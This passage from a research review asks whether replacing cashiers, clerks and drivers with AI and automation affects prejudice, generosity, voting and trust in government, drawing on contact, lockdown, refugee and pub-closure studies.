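Meleady and colleagues studied only increases in contact and call for research on abrupt decreases. The COVID-19 lockdowns caused the largest sudden decrease in recent times. Governments told people to stay at home, and many lost contact with colleagues and strangers, whether they wanted to or not.

Hodson and Meleady happened to survey people at such a moment, because a wave they had planned for January 2021 fell during a national lockdown in Britain. Their measure covered face-to-face contact, so they left this wave out of their main analysis and reported the results that include it separately. That was sensible for most purposes, but it means the main analysis omits the wave in which participants had involuntarily lost contact.

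Kempthorne, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, in *The anatomy of prejudice during pandemic lockdowns*, used the same New Zealand survey as Sengupta and colleagues to measure attitudes directly. Kempthorne's team compared 1,648 people who happened to answer during the country's strict lockdown, between 26 March and 27 April 2020, with 28,679 who had answered in the preceding months, and adjusted for everyone's answers a year earlier.

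During the lockdown, warmth was lower towards Chinese people (by 0.11σ), immigrants (0.10σ), refugees (0.09σ), Asians in general (0.08σ) and Muslims (0.07σ). These differences are about as large as the average benefit of arranged contact in the registered experiments, so at first sight they seem to fit Agar's argument.

The pattern across groups suggests that blame and fear of infection explain the change better than lost contact does. Warmth towards Māori and Pacific Islanders did not change detectably, although a lockdown cuts casual contact with them too. It fell most towards Chinese people, whom many blamed for the virus, and it also fell towards other groups that New Zealanders may regard as foreign. The comparison covers only the first month, which may be too short for lost contact to have an effect, and Kempthorne and colleagues did not measure how much contact anyone had lost.

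Evidence from other countries is mixed. Kempthorne and colleagues cite studies that found more prejudice against immigrants during the pandemic in Greece and Italy. Others found friendlier attitudes towards immigrants among Californians and towards asylum seekers among a group of German men. In Turkey, hostile tweets about refugees began to decline as the authorities restricted movement. Many of these studies lacked representative samples or did not measure the same people's attitudes before the pandemic.

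Fear of infection therefore biases the lockdown evidence towards showing harm from lost contact, and solidarity may bias it the other way. People who feel they face a common threat may think better of their neighbours even while they see less of them, which could hide any harm from lost contact. Job losses, school closures and constant news about the virus also came at the same time.

Abrams, Lalot and colleagues report in *Covid exacerbated the lack of positive intergroup contact, study shows* that in June 2021, 64 percent of British respondents thought the country was becoming more divided and 16 percent thought it was becoming more united. They think the pandemic probably worsened a lack of contact between groups, but do not present a measurement of that change. They also found that favourable attitudes were ten times more strongly related to the quality of contact than to its quantity.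 If that difference reflects cause and effect, losing many indifferent encounters would matter less than losing a few good ones.

Automation could provide a cleaner test than lockdowns did, because it removes encounters without a disease spreading at the same time. When a supermarket chain converts its stores in stages, or a robotaxi company enters cities one after another, customers lose contact with workers at different times. Researchers could survey the same customers before and after each conversion and compare them with customers whose service had not yet changed. They would also need to ask which workers the customers used to talk to, since shoppers who already used the machines would lose little contact.

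## Experiments comparing human and automated service

Researchers can test some effects of automation by having some people deal with a machine and others with a person, then comparing how the two groups feel and behave. Most of these experiments have measured generosity, mood or attitudes toward employees, and hardly any have measured attitudes toward other ethnic groups.

### Generosity after AI service

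The closest match to Agar's scenario is a set of experiments by the marketing researchers Sharon Ng, Xiaoyan (Jenny) Liu and Chi Hoang. *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026), a summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where Ng works, describes experiments involving grocery stores, hotels and restaurants. Compared with participants who dealt with human staff, those who dealt with an AI-run service were less willing to give to charity, volunteer or make choices that helped other people. The difference appeared with both physical robots and AI that had no body, so the machine's appearance was probably not the cause.

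Willingness to help is part of social cohesion, so this result bears on the question more directly than most of the contact research. Linking it to cohesion also takes fewer steps than Agar's argument, because the worker doesn't have to belong to another group and no attitude has to spread from the worker to anyone else. If the result holds up, automation could weaken cohesion even where customers and staff all come from the same group.

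The size of the effect is unclear. The university's summary contains no sample sizes or effect sizes, and the article was still forthcoming in June 2026. A drop in donors from 50 to 48 percent would fit the summary's wording as well as a drop from 50 to 30. Some participants only imagined the shopping trip, so their answers may show how they expect to behave rather than how they would behave. The summary also omits how long the effect lasted. It may fade by the evening, though a small effect repeated several times a week could add up.

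Ng and her colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker sense of social connection. Participants who dealt with AI reported feeling less connected to others, and that feeling, rather than any sense of threat, statistically accounted for their lower generosity. This evidence is weak on its own, because people who feel disconnected may be less generous for other reasons. A further experiment gives better support, because the difference in generosity between AI and human service largely disappeared when the researchers first reminded participants of their existing relationships.

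Company had a similar effect. Participants who imagined shopping in an AI-run store with family or friends were as willing to volunteer as those who used a staffed store. Everyday life may often provide such reminders and company, since many people shop with a partner or a child. If so, AI service would reduce willingness to volunteer mainly among people who shop alone and have few relationships to be reminded of.

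In field and online experiments, the researchers also changed how a business presented its AI. When the business said it had introduced the technology to make shopping faster, easier or less stressful, people volunteered or donated about as readily as after human service. This fits the explanation less well, because a message about convenience doesn't connect the shopper with anybody. Customers may instead resent a company that seems to have replaced its staff to cut costs, and the message may remove that resentment. If so, the effect should fade as automated service becomes normal. None of these remedies brings back a worker, so even if they all restored generosity, customers would still lose the encounters between groups that concern Agar.

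### Friendly machines and the workers who remain

Many companies use AI alongside people, for example by having a chatbot answer simple questions before an employee takes over. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) tested whether such AI changes how customers see the employees.

In Kim and McGill's theory, people look for two abilities in a mind: the ability to think and plan, and the ability to feel. People are used to machines that calculate, but a machine that seems to feel comes closer to their idea of a human, though they still credit it with less of a mind than a person has. If they begin to think of machines and people as similar, their idea of a person shifts towards the machine. Kim and McGill call this shift dehumanization, by which they mean crediting people with somewhat less thought and feeling, not denying that they are human.

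In each of five preregistered online studies, some participants saw or read about an AI with more emotional ability, and others saw or read about one with less.

| What participants saw or read about | Participants | Outcome | More emotional AI | Less emotional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | 195 | Support for poor working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
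| The same videos, robot with ordinary abilities | 451, with the next row | Seeing people as less human (1 to 7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| The same videos, robot with X-ray and infrared vision | | Seeing people as less human (1 to 7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| A therapy program, or one that analyses surveys | 651, with a third group | Seeing people as less human (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| AI's emotional skill, or its emotional limits | 280 | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
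| A customer-service assistant | 331 | Donated a bonus to service staff | 37% | 50% |

The working conditions in the first study included capsule rooms for factory workers and wristbands that track every movement. In the gift-card study, participants read about harsh treatment of Amazon's warehouse workers, then chose whether to receive an Amazon or a Costco card if they won a draw. The third group in the therapy study read about a program that diagnoses illness, which they considered clever but not sensitive. They saw people as no less human than the survey-program group did. The robot with X-ray vision reversed the effect, perhaps because it was so unlike a person that people seemed more human by contrast.

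The 13-point gap in donations is about 0.26 standard deviations, more than the average effect of arranged contact in registered experiments. But if the two groups were about the same size, its uncertainty range is roughly 2 to 24 points, and several of the other central results were barely statistically significant. Two of the studies also allow other explanations. In one, an article about AI's astonishing progress may have made a technology company's gift card more attractive. In the other, the donation study, only the text about the less emotional assistant mentioned that a customer might be connected to a human operator, which may have made those participants think of the staff sooner.

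Kim and McGill compared kinds of AI with each other, not with human service, so their results don't show that replacing a worker makes people think less of workers. The results are more relevant to which machine a company chooses. On their theory, a self-checkout till does no harm because nobody thinks it has feelings, but a voice bot that sympathizes about a lost parcel might lead callers to treat the next human agent worse. *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary from the London School of Economics, where Kim works, recommends telling customers explicitly when they are dealing with a real person.

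Other researchers have found almost the opposite. *Empathetic AI Encounters* (2025) reports that people were more inclined to donate and volunteer after dealing with a more empathetic AI than after dealing with a less empathetic one, and suggests that users pick up the empathy the AI displays. Both teams found that emotional skill makes an AI seem more human, but they disagree about how this affects people's treatment of others. Kim and McGill's participants only watched or read about the AI, while some participants in the other experiments had a live exchange with it, which is closer to real service. Differences in the outcomes measured don't fully explain the disagreement, because Kim and McGill found in a supplementary study that a humanlike-looking AI reduced donations to a humanitarian charity.

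Bad treatment by a machine may also affect how people treat others. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments in which 2,425 participants received an unfair allocation from either an AI or a human, then made a decision that affected other people. Those treated unfairly by the AI were less likely to act for others' benefit than those treated unfairly by a human. If a bot wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer can't blame a worker's ethnic group, which may protect that group, but the customer may be less considerate to the next person they deal with. The result concerns unfair decisions, so it doesn't show that correct automated service has the same effect.

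### Weak ties and talking to strangers

Research on mood also suggests that small exchanges matter. Cox expects AI service to reduce chances for weak ties, such as a slight acquaintance with a cashier. An article on the popular website Upworthy claims that self-checkout eliminates one of the last weak-tie interactions many people can count on, but it offers no measurements.

In her lecture slides *Talking to Strangers*, the psychologist Gillian Sandstrom describes one of her studies, in which people used hand-held clickers to count their interactions and reported their well-being on six days. Those who had more interactions with weak ties were happier on average and felt a stronger sense of belonging. People also tended to be happier on days when they had more of these interactions than usual.

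Mood therefore seems to follow day-to-day changes in a person's contact, unlike prejudice in the panel studies. However, Sandstrom compared contact and mood on the same day, and people in a good mood may talk to more people.

*Is Efficiency Overrated?* (Sandstrom and Dunn, 2014) reports a randomized experiment comparing two ways of buying coffee. According to Michigan Public (2023), a radio broadcaster, the researchers recruited 60 people outside a Starbucks in Vancouver and gave each a gift card. They told 29 of them to smile at the cashier, make eye contact and have a brief conversation, and the other 31 to have their money ready and avoid unnecessary talk. A researcher who didn't know which instructions each person had received met them when they came out.

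The people who had chatted were in a better mood, and Sandstrom and Dunn found initial evidence that a stronger sense of belonging explained the difference. With groups this small, only a difference above about 0.5 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so the published estimate may well exaggerate the benefit.

There is no known direct replication of the coffee-shop study, but a similar experiment gave a similar result. According to DailyGood, a website that republishes articles, researchers asked some Chicago commuters to start a conversation with a stranger and others to travel as usual or in silence. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, and researchers found the same when they repeated the experiment in London. By contrast, the Boston commuters who became more hostile to immigration had only shared a platform with strangers, without needing to talk to them.

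Both groups in Sandstrom and Dunn's coffee-shop study bought their coffee from a person. The study therefore measures what conversation adds to a silent purchase and doesn't compare cashiers with machines, though it is often used to defend cashiers. If a touchscreen took the order, a customer who already orders silently would lose nothing that the study measured. The instructions to be efficient may also have lowered the mood of people who would normally have chatted, and the study had no group who ordered as usual to test this.

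The coffee-shop and commuter experiments measured mood and belonging, not attitudes toward other groups. Sandstrom's slides list conversations with strangers of a different ethnicity among the situations she had yet to study.

Her experiment at the Tate, a British art gallery, measured something somewhat closer to social cohesion. It compared how connected 346 visitors who talked to someone at an exhibit and 344 who did not felt to the other visitors and to people in general. Most of the differences on its six measures were statistically significant or nearly so, but at least one was not. If talking to strangers makes people feel connected, and Ng and her colleagues are right that feeling connected makes them generous, then conversations with service workers may support cooperation in general. Nobody has tested both steps together, and a customer could feel more connected to people like themselves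 without becoming more generous to others.

### Thinking about robots and thinking about outgroups

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) did measure prejudice, and predicted the opposite of what Agar expects. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, they argued that robots make the differences between people look small. A Christian and a Muslim hold different beliefs, but both are made of flesh and blood, so someone who has robots in mind may come to see all humans as one group.

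Six online studies with a total of 3,312 participants tested whether thinking about robot workers changes people's prejudice toward other groups. In one, 323 people read an article that described robots either as taking over more jobs or as a passing fad. Out of four outgroups, those who read that robots were spreading named an average of 0.38 they would refuse to live near, compared with 0.59 among those who read that robots were a fad. In another study, 729 people divided bonuses averaging $100 among the members of an imaginary community. When every member was human, they gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers. When the community included robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero.

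The average effect across the studies was about 0.26σ, but some of it may come from how the questions were asked. In the third study, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of various outgroups as their doctor, their boss or their child's spouse, on a scale from 1 to 100. Those who also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles scored the human outgroups nearly 8 points higher. They may have given immigrants, for example, a higher score because they were comparing them with a robot, even if their feelings about immigrants hadn't changed. The fifth study found no overall effect on prejudice, although people who had written about robots identified with more groups.

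Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, found a less hopeful pattern. In one experiment, 400 people saw news pages, adapted from Jackson and colleagues' materials, that made robots seem more or less threatening. The more threatening version made people less willing to help members of an outgroup, but did not affect their willingness to help their own group. The two teams measured different parts of cohesion, warmth and willingness to help, and these moved in opposite directions. Both results can hold because a person can feel warmer towards immigrants and still be less willing to help them.

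Surveys disagree as well. Jackson and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, whose 12 studies appear in the Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines*, found that people who resist automation tend to dislike immigrants more. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Jackson and colleagues, in their main analysis, subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. After this subtraction, someone who scores high on one question must score lower on others, which pushes correlations between questions below zero.

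No robot served anybody in the studies by Jackson and colleagues, who suggest that the effect may depend on the kind of automation people see. A humanoid robot may look like a member of another group, while a self-checkout till may look like an economic change that makes people compete for jobs, which could increase prejudice. They also report that among 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years had larger increases in prejudice, partly because unemployment rose. Job competition could therefore damage relations between groups even if having fewer encounters with human workers did not.

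### The missing experiment

Ng and her colleagues compared AI with human staff, but they measured generosity rather than prejudice. Jackson and colleagues did measure prejudice, but their experiments compared ideas about robots. I found no experiment that measured prejudice after both automated and human service while varying the group the human worker belonged to.

A short version would need only small changes to the design used by Ng and her colleagues. Researchers could run a temporary shop and randomly assign customers to a machine, a worker from their own ethnic group or a worker from another group. If customers served by the machine ended up more prejudiced than those served by a worker from another group, but no more so than those served by their own group, the cause would be the loss of contact between groups. If they ended up more prejudiced than both, the cause would be the loss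 of human contact of any kind. If customers served by a worker from another group ended up the most prejudiced, removing those encounters would help because they would be doing harm.

Customers should answer the questions about prejudice some weeks later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the shop, so that they can't guess its purpose. The researchers would also need to ask customers whether they noticed which group the worker belonged to, and to measure their behaviour, for instance by having them divide money with a stranger from that group. They should hire many workers for each condition, because with only two or three, one charming cashier could decide the result.

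The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

An experiment would need 1,570 people per group, or 4,700 across three groups, to detect an effect of d = 0.1, which is about what arranged contact achieves. Detecting d = 0.05 would take about 6,300 per group. Surveying everyone beforehand would let researchers adjust for existing attitudes, which would cut these numbers by about half if answers before and after correlated at 0.7.

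An experiment on a single purchase can reveal little about the effects of years of shopping, so a longer one is needed too. A ride-hailing company that runs both robotaxis and ordinary cars could offer regular passengers free rides for six months and randomly assign half of them to driverless cars only. This would test a loss of contact, which the experiments with football teams and barracks did not. Comparing the effects of drivers from different groups would be harder. A company could hardly choose drivers by ethnicity for the sake of research, and if drivers were assigned by chance, passengers who took many trips would differ little in their share of outgroup drivers. For example, if 55 percent of drivers came from another group, most passengers who took 20 rides would have had an outgroup driver on between 9 and 13 of them. Researchers could still compare the robotaxi passengers with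 the others, but they would need the temporary shop to find out whether the worker's group mattered.

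## Effects on voting and political polarization

A slight increase in prejudice from losing service encounters would matter politically only if it changed how people vote, which policies they support or how they feel about political opponents. No study has compared elections in places that automated their shops with elections in places that didn't. The closest evidence comes from studies of coworkers, refugees and closed pubs. Close or organized contact changed votes in some cases, but merely seeing members of another group usually did no good and sometimes did harm.

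### Coworkers and the Sweden Democrats

*Workplace Contact and Support for Anti-Immigration Parties* (Andersson and Dehdari, 2021) studies the Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party founded in 1988 by former members of a neo-Nazi party. The Sweden Democrats won 5.7 percent of the vote in the 2010 national election and close to 13 percent in 2014.

Swedish registers link each employee to a particular workplace. The researchers calculated what share of each Swedish-born worker's coworkers came from outside Europe. Ballots are secret, so they could not see how any individual voted. Instead they averaged these shares across the Swedish-born workers living in each election precinct, an area of about 1,000 eligible voters, and compared the averages with the precinct's results in 2006, 2010 and 2014. They fitted an equation of this form:

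Vₚₜ = βMₚₜ + controls + Φₚ + τₜ + error

V is the Sweden Democrats' percentage of the vote in precinct p at election t, and M is the average share of non-Europeans among residents' coworkers. Φ accounts for whatever stays the same about a precinct, such as a long habit of voting for nationalists, and τ accounts for national swings. So β shows whether a precinct gave the party a smaller share of its vote than usual when its residents had more non-European coworkers than usual. The controls included unemployment, education and the share of non-Europeans living in the precinct.

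A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of non-European coworkers, about 3 percentage points, was associated with a Sweden Democrat vote share 0.43 percentage points lower. That is about four votes in a precinct where 1,000 people vote, or roughly 0.08 standard deviations of the vote share across precincts.

Several checks support a causal reading. Precincts whose residents later gained non-European coworkers had not already been turning away from the party. The result also held for people who had not moved between elections. But firms and workers still choose each other, and the estimate ranged from 0.30 to 0.81 points depending on the controls.

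The effect depended on the kind of work people did. Andersson and Dehdari divided occupations into high-skill and low-skill, and workplaces at the median size of 57 employees. The table shows the percentage-point change in the party's vote share for a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of contact.

| Non-European coworkers | Small workplaces | Large workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Same skill level | −0.48 | +0.35 |
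| Different skill level | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Neither figure for coworkers of a different skill level is distinguishable from zero. Andersson and Dehdari think people who do similar work have to cooperate in a small workplace, but in a large one they can avoid one another while still seeing each other as rivals for jobs.

This is discouraging for Agar's argument. Contact between colleagues of different skill levels, such as an engineer and a cleaner, had no detectable effect on votes. Across workplaces of all sizes, the estimate was an increase of 0.08 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.02 to 0.17. Errors in measuring contact may have pulled the estimate towards zero. Still, customers have less to do with cashiers than most people have with their colleagues, so a larger effect at the checkout would be surprising.

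Automation might affect votes more through the staff, by changing who works together. Many cafés and small shops have fewer than 57 employees, and natives and immigrants often do the same job there. If the precinct result applied to individuals, someone whose coworkers went from one fifth non-European to none would become about 3 percentage points more likely to vote for the Sweden Democrats. This is a rough extrapolation, because the study mostly observed much smaller changes.

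### Refugees who passed through and refugees who stayed

In 2015 and early 2016, more than a million asylum seekers crossed the sea from Turkey to Greece. Most left the islands within about a day of landing, so residents saw many of them but got to know hardly any. Hangartner, Dinas and colleagues (2019) used these arrivals to measure the effect of exposure in *Does Exposure to the Refugee Crisis Make Natives More Hostile?*

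Refugees may prefer to go where people welcome them, which would make exposure appear to cause friendliness. To avoid this problem, the researchers used each island's distance from Turkey, which largely determined whether boats arrived. Samos, Chios and Lesvos received more than five refugees per resident, while islands more than 50 kilometres from the Turkish coast received none. The two groups of islands had voted similarly before the crisis.

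The researchers interviewed 2,070 islanders by telephone in early 2017, about a year after the arrivals had nearly stopped. Residents of the exposed islands were 0.24σ more hostile towards asylum seekers, 0.13σ more hostile towards Muslims and 0.33σ more inclined to act politically against refugees. For example, they were 14 percentage points less likely to promise part of a possible €100 prize to the United Nations refugee agency. Only 8 percent of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, but the rate was similar on exposed and unexposed islands.

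Steinmayr (2021), in *Contact versus Exposure*, studied Upper Austria, where some municipalities housed asylum seekers and large numbers of people crossed through others on the German border in a few hours. Exposure raised the far-right vote by about 1.5 percentage points in the border municipalities, while contact lowered it by about 4 points in those that housed asylum seekers.

Municipalities that accept asylum seekers may differ politically from those that refuse them. Steinmayr therefore compared places with and without buildings that could house large groups, such as homes for the elderly or for students, as he explains in a plain-language account of the research, *Did the Refugee Crisis Contribute to the Recent Rise of Far-Right Parties* (2017). Having such a building made a municipality much more likely to receive refugees, for reasons unrelated to changes in local opinion. After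 the refugees moved in, many municipalities introduced them in the local paper and held events where residents could meet them. The 4-point drop is therefore an effect of organized contact, and it was measured against a statewide rise in which the far-right Freedom Party doubled its vote to over 30 percent.

Other researchers have reached less hopeful conclusions about refugees who stay. The Loop's *Backlash against asylum seekers in Austria* reports 2017 survey data in which people in areas that had housed asylum seekers viewed them more negatively than people elsewhere did. Ferwerda and Riaz (2025), in *Limited backlash?*, found that in Berlin, refugee housing within 150 metres of a precinct's centre raised the vote for the far-right Alternative for Germany by about 2.6 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 5.1. They found no effect at 250 metres. Fremerey, Hörnig and Schaffner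 (2024), in *Becoming neighbors with refugees and voting for the far-right?*, found nearly the reverse across Germany, where refugee inflows raised the far-right vote in a county as a whole but not in the immediate neighbourhood.

Refugees passing through have a more consistent effect. Steinmayr cites a companion study which found that arrivals on the Greek islands increased support for the extremist party Golden Dawn. *No Country for Asylum Seekers?* found that Hungarian settlements along the refugees' route voted more strongly against refugees in a 2016 referendum.

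These studies count against the assumption that briefly seeing members of another group is enough to improve political attitudes. But they don't imply that seeing immigrant cashiers makes customers hostile, or that removing cashiers would make customers friendlier. Hangartner and colleagues attribute the hostility on the islands mainly to disorder, including piles of rubbish and an overwhelmed government, whereas shops are orderly and cashiers are there to help.

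### How contact can change a vote

*Context and Contact* (Nathan and Sands, 2023) reviews 67 articles on how encounters between ethnic groups affect politics, and sorts them by how deep and long-lasting the encounters were. People cooperate as equals in deep encounters, but are merely near each other in casual ones. Long-lasting encounters can involve the same person repeatedly or many members of a group in turn.

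This scheme helps to explain the Austrian results, since housing refugees gave residents a chance of deep, lasting contact and the border crossings did not. A regular shopper's encounters with staff would count as lasting but casual, the combination that Allport expected to increase prejudice. Several studies of such contact, including the one on the Greek islands, found harm. But Nathan and Sands also cite evidence, including Bollen's work in Ghana, that seeing the same individuals repeatedly may reduce the harm.

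Contact can also affect voting without changing prejudice. Nathan and Sands describe research in Ghana showing that people who live among a larger ethnic group become more likely to vote for that group's party because they expect it to direct resources to the area, whether or not they like their neighbours. Nathan and Sands also cite an American study by Hopkins in which contact with immigrants produced anti-immigrant politics only when political leaders had made immigration a prominent issue.

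Most experiments change how much contact a few people have with others and leave their surroundings unchanged. Automation affects whole towns, so it can also change local incomes, the condition of the high street and the issues candidates campaign on. A supermarket chain that replaced its cashiers might influence an election without changing its customers' views of immigrants. Hopkins's result suggests that the same loss of contact could have different effects depending on whether immigration was an election issue.

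### Closed pubs and independent shops

When a pub closes, people lose a place to meet, and researchers have linked such closures to support for the radical right. In *Drinking Alone*, Bolet (2021) combined a survey that followed British voters from 2013 to 2016 with records of pub closures in England and Wales. She focused on community pubs, roughly defined as those outside high streets in poorer areas and run by independent owners or Wetherspoon. People in districts with more closures were more likely to support the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned against immigration and membership of the European Union.

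Bolet reports a 4.3-percentage-point increase for one additional closure "relative to the total number of pubs per district". Read literally, this means one closure for every pub in the district, so losing a single pub would have a much smaller effect. The increase was larger in deprived districts but no larger where immigration was higher. She compared districts within the same region and adjusted for many district characteristics, but places that lose pubs may also be declining in ways she didn't measure.

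Her proposed mechanism differs from Agar's. Community pubs mostly serve white men with little education and low incomes, and a barman in East London said, "We don't really get any strangers in here." When such a pub closes, its regulars lose contact with people like themselves. They may also see this as a sign that their way of life is disappearing, which makes nostalgic politics more attractive to them. The closure could therefore weaken cohesion even though the pub did little to bring different groups together.

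Bolet's estimate for pub closures can't stand in for the effect of self-checkout. Both are visible changes that residents didn't choose, and some people may see both as signs of decline. But when a pub closes, its regulars lose hours of conversation with friends, while a shopper at a self-checkout loses two minutes with an employee and can still meet neighbours in the aisles.

Wolton, Gasimova and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Space*, examined English local elections between 2011 and 2019. They found that UKIP's vote share rose where independent shops, cafés and other consumer businesses disappeared, but found no such link for branded outlets. Economic decline could also explain this pattern, because struggling areas lose shops and may also turn to populists. To test that explanation, they separated businesses that had been in an area for more than a year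 from newer ones. Both kinds should indicate a healthy economy, but only the older ones were associated with lower support for UKIP. The link was also strongest for places where people socialize, such as pubs, cafés, hairdressers and food shops.

If these results are right, most self-checkout machines are in shops that matter little for voting, since supermarket chains have been their main users. Online shopping is a bigger concern because it takes customers from independent shops and may close them. AI shopping agents could speed this up. Automation could also have the opposite effect if it cut costs enough to keep open a village shop that would otherwise have closed.

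It is less clear why losing independent shops changes votes. In Economics Observatory's *Will the state of the high street have political consequences*, Wolton says the number of independent shops has little effect on how much residents trust their neighbours. But areas with more of these shops have more people in local clubs and community organizations. So the political effect doesn't seem to come from small exchanges building trust in strangers, which is how writers such as the American city planning critic Jane Jacobs explained the value of neighbourhood shops.

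Studies of other kinds of closure have found similar results. In *Quand les bars-tabacs ferment*, Subtil (2026) studied 18,000 closures of French bar-tabacs, bars that also sell tobacco, between 2002 and 2022 and concluded that they contributed to the growth of the far-right vote. Wolton adds that the effect was particularly strong in rural areas. University of Warwick's *How empty high streets increase support for populist candidates* describes research on 83,000 vacant premises in 197 English and Welsh towns, which found more support for UKIP where vacancy rates were higher. An empty shop is also a sign of a weak local economy, so the vacancy study is less informative about lost conversation than the study of independent shops.

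### Seeing poverty and supporting redistribution

Agar expects engineers who see low-paid clerks to be more willing to vote for a higher minimum wage. Melissa Sands tested a related idea in *Exposure to inequality affects support for redistribution* (2017). In public places popular with affluent people, petitioners asked passers-by to support a tax on millionaires, and Sands randomly varied whether someone who looked poor was nearby. Across 2,591 requests, people were less willing to sign when that person was there.

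This is nearly the opposite of what Agar predicts. It also differs from the South African petition experiment that Lee-Whiting cites, which Sands ran with Daniel de Kadt in poorer neighbourhoods. There, seeing an expensive car made people more willing to support taxing the wealthy. Together, the two experiments suggest that seeing inequality may push people towards their own financial interests, making poorer people more willing to tax wealth and richer people less generous. If so, poor people who never see the rich may also become less supportive of redistribution, a possibility that Agar doesn't discuss.

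Meeting a cashier differs from seeing a stranger who looks destitute, because the cashier has a job and has just helped the customer, which may make a higher minimum wage seem fair. Signing a petition in the street also differs from voting privately weeks later. Still, in the Norwegian and New Zealand studies described earlier, even sharing a barracks room or having Māori friends did not detectably change people's views on policy. Agar's claim about the engineer's vote therefore has no direct support, and the closest experiment suggests the opposite.

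### Dislike of the other party

Votes for the radical right don't measure affective polarization, which is dislike between supporters of opposing parties. People can switch parties without coming to hate their former allies, and this dislike can grow even when nobody changes their vote. Service encounters are unlikely to reduce it much, because customers and workers rarely learn how the other votes.

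Conversation can reduce dislike of the other party when people know they are talking to an opponent. After the 2020 presidential election, the political scientists Erin Rossiter and Taylor Carlson arranged online conversations about politics between American Democrats and Republicans. Three days later, the conversations had reduced this dislike by 0.36 standard deviations. That is several times the average effect of arranged contact in registered experiments, though online contact has generally produced larger effects than in-person contact.

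Conversations between supporters of rival parties can increase tolerance even when they aren't about politics. In the Mexican experiment described earlier, the participants talked about other things, and those who met as equals remained more tolerant three weeks later. But the researchers had told them which party their partner supported. A customer who enjoys chatting about the weather with a cashier, without knowing that the cashier supports the opposing party, has no reason to think better of that party.

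A purchase would probably seldom have this effect. If one service encounter in fifty reveals the worker's politics, and half of those workers support the other party, the imagined shopper, with ten encounters a week, would knowingly deal with about five political opponents a year. Automation would remove two of those encounters. The rate may be higher in taxis, where there is time to talk about the news, but a political argument with a driver can also go badly.

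Customers may sometimes guess a worker's politics from ethnicity, age or accent. Where parties divide along ethnic lines, friendlier feelings towards an ethnic group could reduce hostility towards the party that most of its members support. None of the experiments on service encounters has tested this.

### Lost jobs

Automation can also influence politics by threatening people's livelihoods, whether or not customers lose contact with workers. Andersson and Dehdari cite a study by Dehdari in which layoff notices to low-skilled native workers increased support for the Sweden Democrats in areas where low-skilled immigrants lived. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) similarly found that people in Western Europe who were more vulnerable to automation gave more support to the radical right and, to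 a much smaller extent, the radical left. That study concerns factory robots, so its findings may not apply to cashiers and call-centre agents, who are more often women and often work part-time.

This evidence is more direct than the evidence on contact because it links economic threats to political choices without relying on a change in prejudice. It also supports Jackson and colleagues' suggestion that job competition can damage relations between groups. The Swedish workers turned to a party that campaigns against immigrants, although their layoff notices may have had nothing to do with immigration.

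Fear of losing a job may also cancel the benefits of contact. Andersson and Dehdari ranked occupations, from managers at the bottom to office clerks at the top, by how routine their tasks are, which indicates how easily computers can take them over. Among natives in the least routine quarter of occupations, having more non-European coworkers was associated with fewer votes for the Sweden Democrats. Among those in the most routine quarter, it was associated with slightly more. The researchers advise caution because they could only study people who still had jobs, and those who had already lost theirs may have been different. If the pattern is real, AI could undo some of the benefits of contact at work even before it replaces anyone.

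Far more people lose contact with service workers than lose jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to have about 342,000 fewer cashiers and customer service representatives by 2035, a decline equal to roughly 0.13 percent of the country's 260 million or so adults. Even if every one of these jobs ended in a layoff, and each laid-off worker became 10 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right candidate, the national vote would shift by only about 0.013 points. The shift would be the same if losing contact with service workers made the average adult 0.013 points more likely to vote that way. Lost jobs are therefore likely to sway elections only if layoffs also frighten or anger many people who keep their jobs, or if the layoffs are concentrated in a few places.

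When a shop replaces its cashiers with AI, customers lose contact with them and the cashiers may lose their jobs, so either could explain a later change in local voting. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing votes near shops that laid off their cashiers with votes near shops that moved them to warehouses or back rooms, since customers would lose the same contact in both cases.

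## Effects on trust in government and democratic legitimacy

Like a cashier, a clerk at a benefits office is a stranger whom the citizen would probably not otherwise meet, but the clerk also acts for the state. Replacing the clerk with an AI system could therefore damage cohesion between people and the state even if it didn't affect relations between ethnic groups.

The main concern here is *legitimacy*, the belief that those who govern have the right to do so. It differs from satisfaction with a service. Someone may like the government's passport website and still think the government has no right to rule, or hate a tax bill but pay it because they accept that parliament can tax them. Trust in government falls between satisfaction and legitimacy, since people may trust a government because it performs well or because they think it means well. Researchers usually measure trust or perceived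 fairness, and only sometimes legitimacy itself.

### The state at the counter

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have some freedom in how they apply the rules. Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats. Few people ever meet a minister, so for many citizens these employees are the only representatives of the state they deal with. A caseworker who accepts a late form, or asks about a missing payslip, decides how the policy affects that person.

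Lipsky also stressed that clients of such offices have little choice about being there. Someone who needs unemployment benefit can't go to a competitor, so the encounter is even less voluntary than Agar's taxi rides. But Lipsky described how overworked officials ration their time, make people wait and sort them by stereotype, and AI might do away with some of that.

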